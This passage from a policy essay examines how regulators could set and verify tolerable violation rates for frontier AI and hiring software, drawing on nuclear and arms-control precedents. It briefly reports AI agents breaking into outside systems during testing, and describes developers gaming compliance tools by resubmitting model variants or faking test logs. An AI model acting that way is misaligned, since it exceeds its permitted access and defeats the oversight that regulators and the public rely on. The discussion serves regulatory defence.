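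The chance that a violation causes a catastrophe, q, also depends on which rules developers break and when. Suppose 5% of new models would fail a safety test, and releasing one of those carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. If developers skip the test at random, q is 0.5%. If they skip it only when they correctly expect the model to fail, q is 10%. An estimate based on typical models could therefore be 20 times too low.

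Nuclear regulation offers precedents for B. *Affirmative safety* (2024) reports that American regulators require reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that British regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

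Those limits apply to each plant, whereas B covers a whole industry. A fleet of 100 reactors, each at the American limit, would have about a 1% chance of core damage somewhere every year. The British figures also describe the danger to one person. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes this individual risk from societal risk, the probability of an event that kills many people, which B has to limit.

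A budget also has to match the size of the catastrophe. A 0.1% yearly chance adds up to about 9.5% over a century. That may be bearable for an accident that injures 51 people, which is enough to count as a catastrophe under SB 53, but few people would accept it for human extinction. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper on particle colliders, starts from a British policy that a nuclear waste site must have at most a one in a million yearly chance of killing about five people. It argues that a consistent policy would keep the risk of killing everyone far below 10^-15 a year. With that budget and a q of 1%, the tolerable violation rate is far below one in 100 trillion.

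Economists can reach a more permissive answer by counting the benefits of AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how high a probability of disaster a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. Choosing between such methods is partly a moral decision, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that regulators should make it through a democratic process. When that paper appeared in February 2025, no AI developer had explicitly stated the probability of harm it would accept.

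Company safety frameworks are little help in setting B because most use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, not how likely harm is. Ziosi and colleagues also report that developers increasingly measure "marginal risk", the extra danger compared with a baseline such as a competitor's model. If every developer compares itself with the others, each release can look acceptable while the total danger keeps rising. If each of 50 releases in a year adds a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, the total is about 0.5%, five times the budget in the example. An industry-wide budget would account for this total, but someone would have to divide it among competing companies.

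### Why inspectors cannot confirm a rate of 0.2%

Suppose inspectors check n randomly chosen releases, never overlook a violation, and find none. If the true violation rate is v, the chance of that result is (1 − v)^n. Rates that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time are implausible, so the highest plausible rate solves

(1 − v)^n = 0.05, which gives v ≈ 3/n

The inspectors need about 1,500 inspections without a violation to show that the rate is below 0.2%. At 50 releases a year, that takes thirty years. By then, the early inspections would be weak evidence of the current rate.

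After one year with 50 clean inspections, the violation rate could still be as high as 6%. If q is 1%, that rate would mean a 3% chance of catastrophe each year, which is thirty times the budget.

Inspectors who sometimes overlook violations need even more time. If they find a violation only a fraction d of the time, the bound becomes 3/(nd).

| Violations that an inspection finds | Clean inspections needed | Years at 50 a year |
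|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,500 | 30 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 60 |
| 33% | about 4,500 | about 90 |
| 6% | 25,000 | 500 |

The last row uses the detection rate that New York City's reviewers would have had if every problem the Comptroller found was a real violation. If inspectors could never detect a certain kind of violation, no number of clean inspections would put a limit on how often it occurs. Finding a single violation also raises the number of inspections needed. Perfect inspectors would then need about 2,400 inspections, or 47 years, to show that the rate is below 0.2%.

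Counting smaller units doesn't avoid the problem. An agency could check 30 safety tests for each of 50 releases and collect 1,500 clean results in one year. That would show that developers skip fewer than 0.2% of tests. But if skipping any one of the 30 makes a release unlawful, up to about 6% of releases could still be in violation, which is no better than checking 50 whole releases.

Inspections are much better at showing that a violation rate is too high than at showing that it is low enough. If 10% of releases violated the rule, 50 perfect inspections would find at least one violation 99.5% of the time. A year of inspections that found no violations would therefore be strong evidence against widespread violation, but it could not show that the risk is within the budget.

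American aviation regulators allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* converts to one per 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane. Showing by counting failures that a plane meets this limit would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, so manufacturers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts and how many would have to fail together. AI developers can't yet calculate their risk this way with confidence, because nobody knows how often their safeguards fail or whether they fail together.

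### Militarily significant violations

Arms control negotiators also couldn't promise to detect every violation, so they asked which ones mattered. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) cites a standard that the American negotiator Paul Nitze proposed in hearings on the INF Treaty. In that 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles. Nitze called verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. By this standard, the treaty could succeed even if smaller violations went undetected.

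Hafemeister, a former Senate staff member, applied this standard to the Soviet record under the treaty. An official American report listed six violations. For example, inspectors found two missiles at a base from which the Soviets should have removed them, and for ten days in 1990 the Soviets blocked the X-raying of missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister judged none of the six militarily significant and blamed most on sloppiness. Over the same period, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles.

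A seventh case was more worrying. In early 1990 the United States learned that three Eastern European countries had Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty covered. The Soviets had not declared these 72 missiles, which equal about 4% of the number they destroyed. East Germany revealed their existence by announcing that it was eliminating its own, and American monitoring had not detected them.

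People also disagreed about which violations were significant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* rejects the assumption that small violations were "irrelevant" and argues that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant. Its examples include a new intercontinental missile and missile-tracking radars. Hafemeister agrees that one of these radars, at Krasnoyarsk, clearly broke a treaty, but argues that it could have done little to help shoot down American missiles. An AI authority should expect similar disputes unless it defines in advance what counts as a significant violation.

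Small violations can also add up or test an inspector's response. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's standard to the Senate but added that verification should detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

### How nuclear inspectors define significance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expresses the same idea in numbers. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. The agency also estimates the "conversion time", or how long it would take to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The 2001 edition of the agency's safeguards glossary set a target for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

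| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection target (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For plutonium metal, the target allowed inspectors more time than a violator needed to make the parts. Transporting the metal and assembling the bomb would take longer, but a response could still have come too late.

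The agency uses the significant quantity to decide how many items to check. If a store has N items and a violator would have to tamper with D of them to obtain a significant quantity, inspectors who accept a probability β of missing the diversion check

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Suppose a store holds 500 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each. A violator needs four of them to get 8 kg. To have a 90% chance of detecting that theft, inspectors must check 219 containers. To have the same chance of detecting the theft of a single container, they would have to check 450. Inspectors can therefore do about half the work if they accept that smaller thefts may go undetected.

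The 2001 glossary gave 90% as the "high" detection probability for such sampling plans and 20% as the "low" one, so some plans had an 80% chance of missing a significant diversion. At 20%, inspectors would check only 28 containers. These figures covered only checks of nuclear material against records, and the agency also used seals and cameras. The figures also assumed accurate measurements. An inspector must both select a tampered container and recognize that something is missing, so crude instruments may not detect a violator who takes a little from many containers.

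### Small overruns of a computing limit

Shavit applies similar reasoning to a cap on the computing used to train AI models. Research on scaling suggests that a model's prediction error falls only slowly as computing increases, so a developer that exceeds the cap by less than a factor of two may gain little. Shavit designs the chip sampling to catch a twofold overrun, which is in effect the significant quantity.

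Shavit's paper acknowledges a weakness in this argument. Researchers can predict a model's average error fairly well, but not what it will be able to do. If a dangerous ability appears just above the cap, even a small overrun could be enough to produce it. Baker and colleagues add that proving a model stayed under a computing limit doesn't show that the limit prevents the danger it was meant to prevent. A legislature could allow for this uncertainty by setting the cap well below the level that worries it.

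Better algorithms make the problem worse. Suppose they halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A lawful run at the cap then produces a model as capable as one that would have required twice the cap a year earlier. An undetected run at twice the cap therefore gives the violator an ability one year before lawful developers get it. That lead may be minor in an ordinary market but serious in a military race.

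After three years, improved algorithms make a run at the cap equivalent to a run eight times that size at the start, and an undetected run at twice the cap equivalent to one 16 times the cap. By then, the improved algorithms have weakened the cap far more than small violations have. Even perfect enforcement will not prevent the danger if the authority never adjusts the cap. But if the authority lowered the cap to an eighth of its original level to keep up, a company that needed 60 inspections a year would need about 480.

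Detecting violations in time is also harder than with plutonium. Shavit's scheme aims to catch a run within 30 days of its end, which is too late to stop the developer from copying the model. A developer with 30,000 H100 chips would need about three months to go from a cap of 10^26 FLOPs to twice that amount, which gives inspectors some time to intervene, but a developer with 300,000 chips would need only nine days. Inspectors could catch a run before it breaks the rule by sampling continuously, as Shavit suggests, and planning around half the cap, which would roughly double the number of inspections.

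If a released model lacks a safeguard, the time available to respond depends on how the developer released it. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, and detection within a day could still prevent most of the misuse. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so an authority that wants to prevent the harm has to check the safeguard before publication.

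### Whether any violation is tolerable

Some people would reject all these calculations for the worst catastrophes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that avoiding extinction requires coordination among all relevant companies and governments. If a single project could build a system that kills everyone, a treaty that 99% of developers obey may still fail. On this view, q in the formula is close to 100% and B is tiny, so the tolerable rate is practically zero. Companies might also treat a published tolerable rate as permission to break the rule occasionally.

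The usual reply is that no enforcement system can guarantee zero violations. The preface to a 1985 book on verification from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls total certainty "unobtainable" and focuses instead on what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. A government that insisted on certainty of compliance before adopting any rule would never adopt one. Suppose that without a rule, 25 of 50 releases a year would lack an important safeguard, and each of those 25 had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The yearly risk of catastrophe would be about 22%. A rule that only 2% of releases violated would cut that risk to 1%, which is still ten times the 0.1% budget but far lower than the risk without a rule.

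That comparison assumes the releases would go ahead anyway. If the government would otherwise have banned them, an imperfect safety rule could increase the danger by making risky releases look acceptable. But some people would violate a ban too, so its supporters have to estimate how many would and how dangerous their projects would be.

A legislature can forbid every violation and still plan for some to go undetected. It can use the rate it is willing to tolerate to help decide how much to spend on enforcement and whether to permit the activity at all, while companies remain liable for every violation that is discovered. Even strict enforcement won't eliminate all violations. The SIPRI book concludes that verification deters secret violations large enough to matter militarily, but has little effect on parties that stretch a limit slightly or interpret an ambiguous clause in their favor.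 AI developers could likewise exploit a vague term such as "substantially modified" in SB 53.

Supporters of zero tolerance are right that some tolerable rates are too low for any enforcer to achieve. With a q of 10% and a budget of 0.01%, developers could commit only one violation every thousand years, and no agency could guarantee that. A legislature that believed those numbers would have to allow fewer releases, require backup safeguards that make each violation less dangerous, or forbid the activity.

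## Building a regime around an expected violation rate

A regulator that expects some violations to go undetected can choose its target rate, inspections, legal limit and sanctions together, so that each makes up for weaknesses in the others. In Arguedas's (2008) model of pollution control, the regulator sets the standard and the chance of inspection together, and the best policy may leave some noncompliance. A city can base its regime for hiring tools largely on measured violation rates. For frontier models, the tolerable rate may be too low to measure, so the regime also needs advance approval and safeguards that work after a violation. Amounts in these two designs are illustrative unless a source is named.

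### Hiring tools: scope, target and inspections

New York City can't tell which employers break its hiring law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. A better regime would require every employer that screens applicants with software to register and either file an audit or explain why it doesn't need one. A computer could then find employers that file nothing, and inspectors could test the explanations.

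The next step is to set a target violation rate. Suppose again that 10,000 employers in a city use hiring software and 30% violate the audit rule. Each violation now does $15,000 of harm a year and a simple audit costs $2,000, so preventing a violation saves society $13,000. If enforcement costs rise as in the earlier example, the city should spend an extra $4.8 million a year to cut the rate to 22%. Cutting it further, to 20%, would cost another $3.2 million and save only $2.6 million. If an audit cost $20,000, it would cost more than the harm it prevented, and by this test the city shouldn't require audits.

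The target should cover results as well as paperwork. Hadfield and Clark's suggested outcomes for private regulators include a ban on hiring practices with an unjustifiable disparate impact. A city that runs its own inspections can pursue the same outcome by tracking both the share of employers without a valid audit and the share whose tools select some groups far less often than others.

The $4.8 million could pay for:

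- 400 inspections of randomly chosen employers, at $2,000 each;
- 1,000 inspections of employers that look suspicious because of complaints, odd audit results or doubtful exemption claims;
- $2 million worth of reminders, guidance and staff to read filings.

If inspectors recognize every violation, the random inspections measure the violation rate to within about 4 percentage points. At a true rate of 22%, they find about 88 violators. If half of the suspicious employers are in violation, the targeted inspections find 500. Allowing for overlap, the city catches about 570 of its 2,200 violators, or roughly a quarter. It must keep the two sets of results separate, because pooling them would give a violation rate of 42%, almost twice the true figure.

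An employer that knows how to avoid suspicion faces only the 4% chance of a random inspection. The fine for a full year without an audit must therefore exceed $50,000 for the expected fine to be more than the $2,000 cost of an audit. A fine of $100,000 leaves a margin for employers that underestimate their chance of being caught. It equals $274 a day, which is less than New York City already charges.

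In theory, that fine deters every employer that weighs the costs. Most of the remaining violators would be employers that forgot the audit, misread the rule or thought they would never be inspected, which is why so much of the budget goes to reminders and guidance. The city could let employers that report a lapsed audit fix it online for a small fee, since a formal self-reporting scheme can cost more than it saves when violations are minor. The city also needs a complaint line that passes calls to someone who can act on them. It could suspend repeat violators' use of the tool. It could also bar a vendor from selling a tool that has failed several employers' audits, which would protect applicants at many companies at once.

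### Whether a published rate makes violation look normal

Announcing that the city expects 22% of employers to break the rule could encourage others to break it. An employer that had assumed nearly everyone complied might stop paying for audits. The announcement could also encourage compliance, since an employer that thought most of its competitors were cheating would learn that the city expects 78% to comply.

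The city can reduce this risk by requiring the agency to add inspections whenever the measured violation rate rises above the 22% target. Every employer still has a duty to comply and pays when caught. Keeping the target secret would be worse than publishing it, because voters could not judge whether the city was tolerating too many violations.

Honest employers may still resent paying for audits while some violators go uncaught. In this example, the 7,800 employers that comply each spend $2,000 a year, or $15.6 million in total, and a violator that is never caught saves that $2,000. But even a violator that avoids suspicion faces expected fines of $4,000, so cheating loses money on average. If fines averaged $10,000, because most violators had missed only a few weeks, they would raise about $5.7 million and cover the cost of the extra enforcement. The money should go to the city's general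 budget, because an agency that kept it would gain from violations.

### A limit stricter than the danger point

A legal limit can include a margin so that a small violation does little harm. Suppose a city considers a hiring tool harmful if it selects one group at less than 0.8 times the rate of the most-selected group. The city could set the legal minimum at 0.85, so that a tool slightly below the limit would still be above 0.8.

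Economists disagree about whether weak enforcement justifies a stricter limit. W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser advised agencies that can't enforce full compliance to choose a looser standard in most circumstances. Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, showed that this advice depends on how the penalty is structured. Viscusi and Zeckhauser's model used the same penalty for violations of any size.

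An example shows why this matters. An employer's tool has a ratio of 0.70, and each improvement of 0.05 costs $1,000.

| Expected fine | Legal minimum of 0.80 | Legal minimum of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 for any violation | Employer spends $2,000 and complies | Compliance costs $3,000, so the tool stays at 0.70 |
| $1,200 for each 0.05 below the minimum | Employer spends $2,000 and complies | Employer spends $3,000 and complies |

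The stricter limit leaves applicants worse off if the fine is fixed. Under the graduated fine, each improvement saves the employer more than it costs, so the employer meets the limit in full. Jones concluded from American environmental statutes that agencies should often make up for scarce resources with stricter standards. A city that sets a stricter limit for this reason should therefore make its fines rise with the size of the shortfall.

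For frontier training, the margin has to cover more than measurement error. Suppose a legislature thinks that models become dangerous at 10^27 FLOPs of training. Its inspectors may miss overruns of less than a factor of two. By the next yearly revision, better algorithms may double what a given amount of computing can achieve. The legislature also adds a factor of 2.5 in case it has misjudged the danger point. Dividing 10^27 by 2, 2 and 2.5 gives a limit of 10^26 FLOPs.

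That limit is a tenth of the danger point, and enforcing it by sampling chips takes about ten times as many inspections. Immordino and Pagano (2003), in *Design and Enforcement of Legal Standards*, also conclude, in general terms, that stricter standards and more enforcement should go together. A legislature that adds a margin without adding inspectors may get little benefit from it.

### Approval before training and release

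SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before releasing a model, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains, but no official has to approve the release. If the report is false, the state can act only after the release, when it may be too late.

Under an approval regime, a developer may not proceed until a regulator is satisfied. *Certified Safe* (2024) bases such a regime on the US aviation authority's certification of aircraft designs. A developer would have to show through experiments that its model is safe before selling it, and in some cases before developing it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring government approval for training a model, publishing its weights, or giving customers access through the developer's servers, and argues that such a regime would be constitutional in the United States.

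A government could gradually introduce approval for large training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers first notify the government of these runs, later submit a risk assessment before each one, and eventually get permission for some of them. The assessment would describe the expected capabilities, security arrangements and planned tests.

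The regime also needs a checkpoint between training and release. In the incidents of summer 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems while developers were still testing the agents, so approval at release would have come too late. A regulator could require developers to get permission before connecting a powerful new model to the internet or using it widely inside the company.

Requiring a license changes which violations are easy to hide. Unlicensed public releases are visible to everyone within hours, so the regulator should detect nearly all of them. A developer can still use a model internally without permission or submit false test results. To guard against false results, the regulator, or an auditor it assigns, should run the most important tests.

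Suppose developers finish 50 models a year, 5% of them are dangerous, and releasing a dangerous one carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. If they release all 50, the yearly chance of catastrophe is about 22%. An approval test that stops 90% of the dangerous models cuts that chance to about 2.5%, which is still 25 times a risk budget of 0.1% a year.

Approval can also be slow. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a federal audit that found the average environmental impact statement in the United States took 1,675 days. An AI model would be obsolete long before then, and delay can be dangerous when the new version fixes a fault in the old one. The American Enterprise Institute prefers mandatory transparency for similar reasons. A statute could give the regulator 60 days to decide and a fast route for security fixes. If the regulator missed the deadline,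 the model should stay unreleased and the decision should pass to a senior official within days, because automatic approval would reward developers for submitting more than the staff could read.

### Safeguards that work after a violation

Some safeguards don't depend on the developer's honesty. A cloud provider can watch for signs of an attack on the servers it rents out, even if the developer has switched off its own monitoring. Companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whichever model designed them. Governments can prepare to isolate a compromised data center or contain an outbreak.

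Each safeguard lowers the chance that a violation leads to catastrophe, which raises the tolerable violation rate. The table starts from the earlier example of 50 releases a year, a 1% chance of catastrophe per violation and a risk budget of 0.1%. It assumes monitoring stops 80% of potential catastrophes, and supplier security and emergency response each stop half of those that remain.

| Safeguards in place | Chance of catastrophe per violation | Tolerable violation rate | Violations tolerated | Clean inspections needed to confirm the rate |
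|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.2% | 1 in ten years | 1,500 |
| Outside monitoring | 0.2% | 1% | 1 in two years | 300 |
| Monitoring and supplier security | 0.1% | 2% | 1 a year | 150 |
| Monitoring, supplier security and emergency response | 0.05% | 4% | 2 a year | 75 |

With all three safeguards, the regulator can set a target it can check. At 50 inspections a year, it needs 18 months without finding a violation to confirm the rate, instead of 30 years. The safeguards would also reduce the risk that remained under the approval regime from 2.5% to about 0.12%, close to the budget.

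These gains depend on the safeguards failing for different reasons. If a tenth of violations defeat all three, for example because the attacker has stolen the model and runs it in secret, the chance of catastrophe per violation is 0.145%. The tolerable rate then falls from 4% to 1.4%, and confirming it takes more than four years. Monitoring at the cloud provider does nothing once a developer has published a model's weights, so approval to publish weights should be harder to get than approval to offer the model online.

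The regulator has to test the safeguards too. It could send harmless imitations of dangerous orders to DNA companies and practice cutting off a model at a data center. It can repeat such tests hundreds of times a year, which is an advantage over inspecting developers. But if the results persuaded the legislature to allow 200 releases a year instead of 50, the tolerable violation rate would drop from 4% to 1%.

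California may soon require some of these measures. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut down their models. The governor's November recommendations include verified shutdown plans and a power to cap the use of AI to design its successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

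### Suspending sales and licenses

A fine of $1 million will not stop a developer that gains $100 million by releasing a model a month early, but a one-month suspension of its sales could. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would lose about $1.7 billion. At a 25% chance of detection, the expected loss is more than $400 million, and it exceeds the gain as long as the chance of being caught and suspended is above 6%.

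This sanction also hurts customers, so officials may hesitate to use it. If they suspended sales in only one of every five cases they detected, the expected loss would be about $83 million, and early release would be profitable. A milder sanction that officials would use may deter better. For example, the regulator could delay the developer's next model, which wouldn't disrupt existing customers. If skipping tests gains a developer one month and the chance of detection is 25%, a delay of more than four months makes skipping them unprofitable, assuming each month is worth about the same.

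Renewable licenses make suspension easier, because the regulator can decline to renew them. A proposed California initiative, which the state's Legislative Analyst's Office has reviewed, would let a commission issue and revoke annual certifications, delay some increases in a model's capabilities, and issue emergency orders.

Engineers could also build the license into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would need a time-limited digital license for certain actions, such as a very large training run. If the developer broke a rule, the authority would not renew the license. This would work even against a developer that ignored court orders, but only on chips designed for it. It would also let whoever controls the licenses act against a single company, so a court should be able to review refusals quickly.

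A license also gives developers a strong reason to report their own problems, because they could lose it for hiding a near miss but keep it by reporting the near miss within 72 hours. The reporting duty must cover near misses, most of which SB 53 leaves out. Whistleblowers are most useful for exposing what developers might hide to get or keep approval, such as falsified test results, so protection should extend to every employee, contractor and outside tester who might know about it.

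### Staff and money

Few agencies could run such a regime today. When the European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030, according to the Czech outlet AI Founders (2026, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*). AI Founders expects that until then complaints will trigger most enforcement, with few random audits.

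A small team can still act quickly. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But these requests depend on what the developer chooses to hand over, and approval requires much more work.

The frontier regime might need the following staff.

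| Work | Staff |
|---|---|
| Evaluating 50 models a year, one staff-year each | 50 |
| Four inspectors at each of 10 developers | 40 |
| Lawyers | 15 |
| Checking chips and data centers | 10 |
| Emergency desk, open day and night | 10 |
| Whistleblower reports | 5 |
| Total | 130 |

Inspectors would check randomly chosen records to measure how often each developer breaks its promises, and spend the rest of their time on the safeguards whose failure would do the most harm.

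With a staff of 130, the agency would cost $39 million a year at $300,000 per person. At $600,000, which is closer to what engineers earn at frontier developers, it would cost $78 million. California analysts expected a proposed board for children's AI standards to cost less, between $7.5 million and $15 million a year, according to O'Keefe and Frazier. The agency would be much smaller than the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees about 90 power reactors as well as other uses of nuclear material and had a budget of roughly $900 million and about 2,800 staff in 2023.

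Enforcement agencies often have far less money than the companies they police. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) reports that the estimated profits from three smuggling cases in 2024 exceeded the yearly enforcement budget of the bureau that polices US chip exports. Developers' fees could fund the AI regulator, as they would under the California initiative. If 10 developers split $39 million in fees equally, each would pay $3.9 million, which is less than 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales. The legislature should fix the fees by law for several years, so that developers can't threaten the regulator's budget after a decision they dislike.

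### Privacy, trade secrets and competition

Heavy monitoring can itself do harm. An inspector of hiring tools needs to know how many applicants from each group a tool selected, but seldom needs their names or résumés. An inspector at a frontier developer may see secrets worth billions of dollars. The regulator should examine models on the developer's premises and keep no copies, because a thief who broke into a central store could take every company's models. Inspectors should also have to wait before taking a job with a rival developer.

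Compliance costs can also weaken competition. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a study that found Europe's data protection law led about a third of apps to leave Google's app store. In the frontier regime, a developer that spent $20 million on compliance on top of its $3.9 million fee would spend almost 5% of its revenue if it sold $500 million a year, but less than 0.05% if it sold $50 billion. Basing fees on revenue would help, though most of the cost is the developer's own compliance spending. The regulator could reduce that spending by accepting a single set of tests for several states, as long as one mistaken test did not then clear a model in all of them.

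### Cheap compliance and cheap concealment

O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually take opposite sides in debates about AI regulation, argue that AI will make much compliance work cheap. AI agents could test models, monitor for incidents, write reports and answer regulators' questions. They would help less with tasks that need people, such as guarding a data center, or that take a fixed time, such as a compulsory six-month wait before publishing a model's weights.

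The two lawyers propose an "automatability trigger," under which a rule takes effect only once AI can handle compliance cheaply. In their example, an official would have to find that a tool can identify which models a law covers, with at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives, for no more than $10,000 per model. The trigger suits hiring audits well. A city could wait to require them until a reliable automated audit costs $2,000, rather than impose a $20,000 audit that does more harm than good.

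A rule that takes effect only once tools make compliance cheap could come too late for catastrophic risks. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous abilities may arrive before those tools. If a month without the rule carries a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of waiting is $1 billion a month, far more than the frontier regime would cost. A legislature could instead start the rule on a fixed date and subsidize the tools for smaller developers.

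If a compliance tool is cheap to run, a dishonest developer can afford to use it to cheat. At $10,000 per check, the developer could run 100 versions of a dangerous model through the tool for $1 million and submit one that passed. If each version had an independent 1% chance of passing by mistake, there would be a 63% chance that at least one passed. O'Keefe and Frazier raise the related danger that someone could use the tool to train a model to design pathogens. The regulator should therefore log every check, limit how many a developer can run, and keep the final test secret.

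AI also makes records easier to fake, because an agent can write thousands of pages of consistent test logs in an afternoon. As AI does more of the work, fewer people know enough to report a violation.

Regulators gain from AI too. In the simple inspection game, 5% of companies violate when inspections are perfect. If AI cut the cost of an inspection by 80% but better concealment meant inspectors found only half of violations, the violation rate would fall to 2%. If inspectors found only a tenth, the rate would rise to 10%. AI is therefore most likely to help enforcement where the evidence comes from someone other than the developer, such as a cloud provider's bills or a regulator's own test of the model, and helps least where the developer's files are the only evidence.

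O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that companies using approved compliance tools might face fewer inspections, unless they manipulate the tool or give it misleading information. But a regulator often needs an inspection to discover that a company has done so. The regulator could reward users of approved tools with fewer targeted inspections while keeping every company eligible for random ones.
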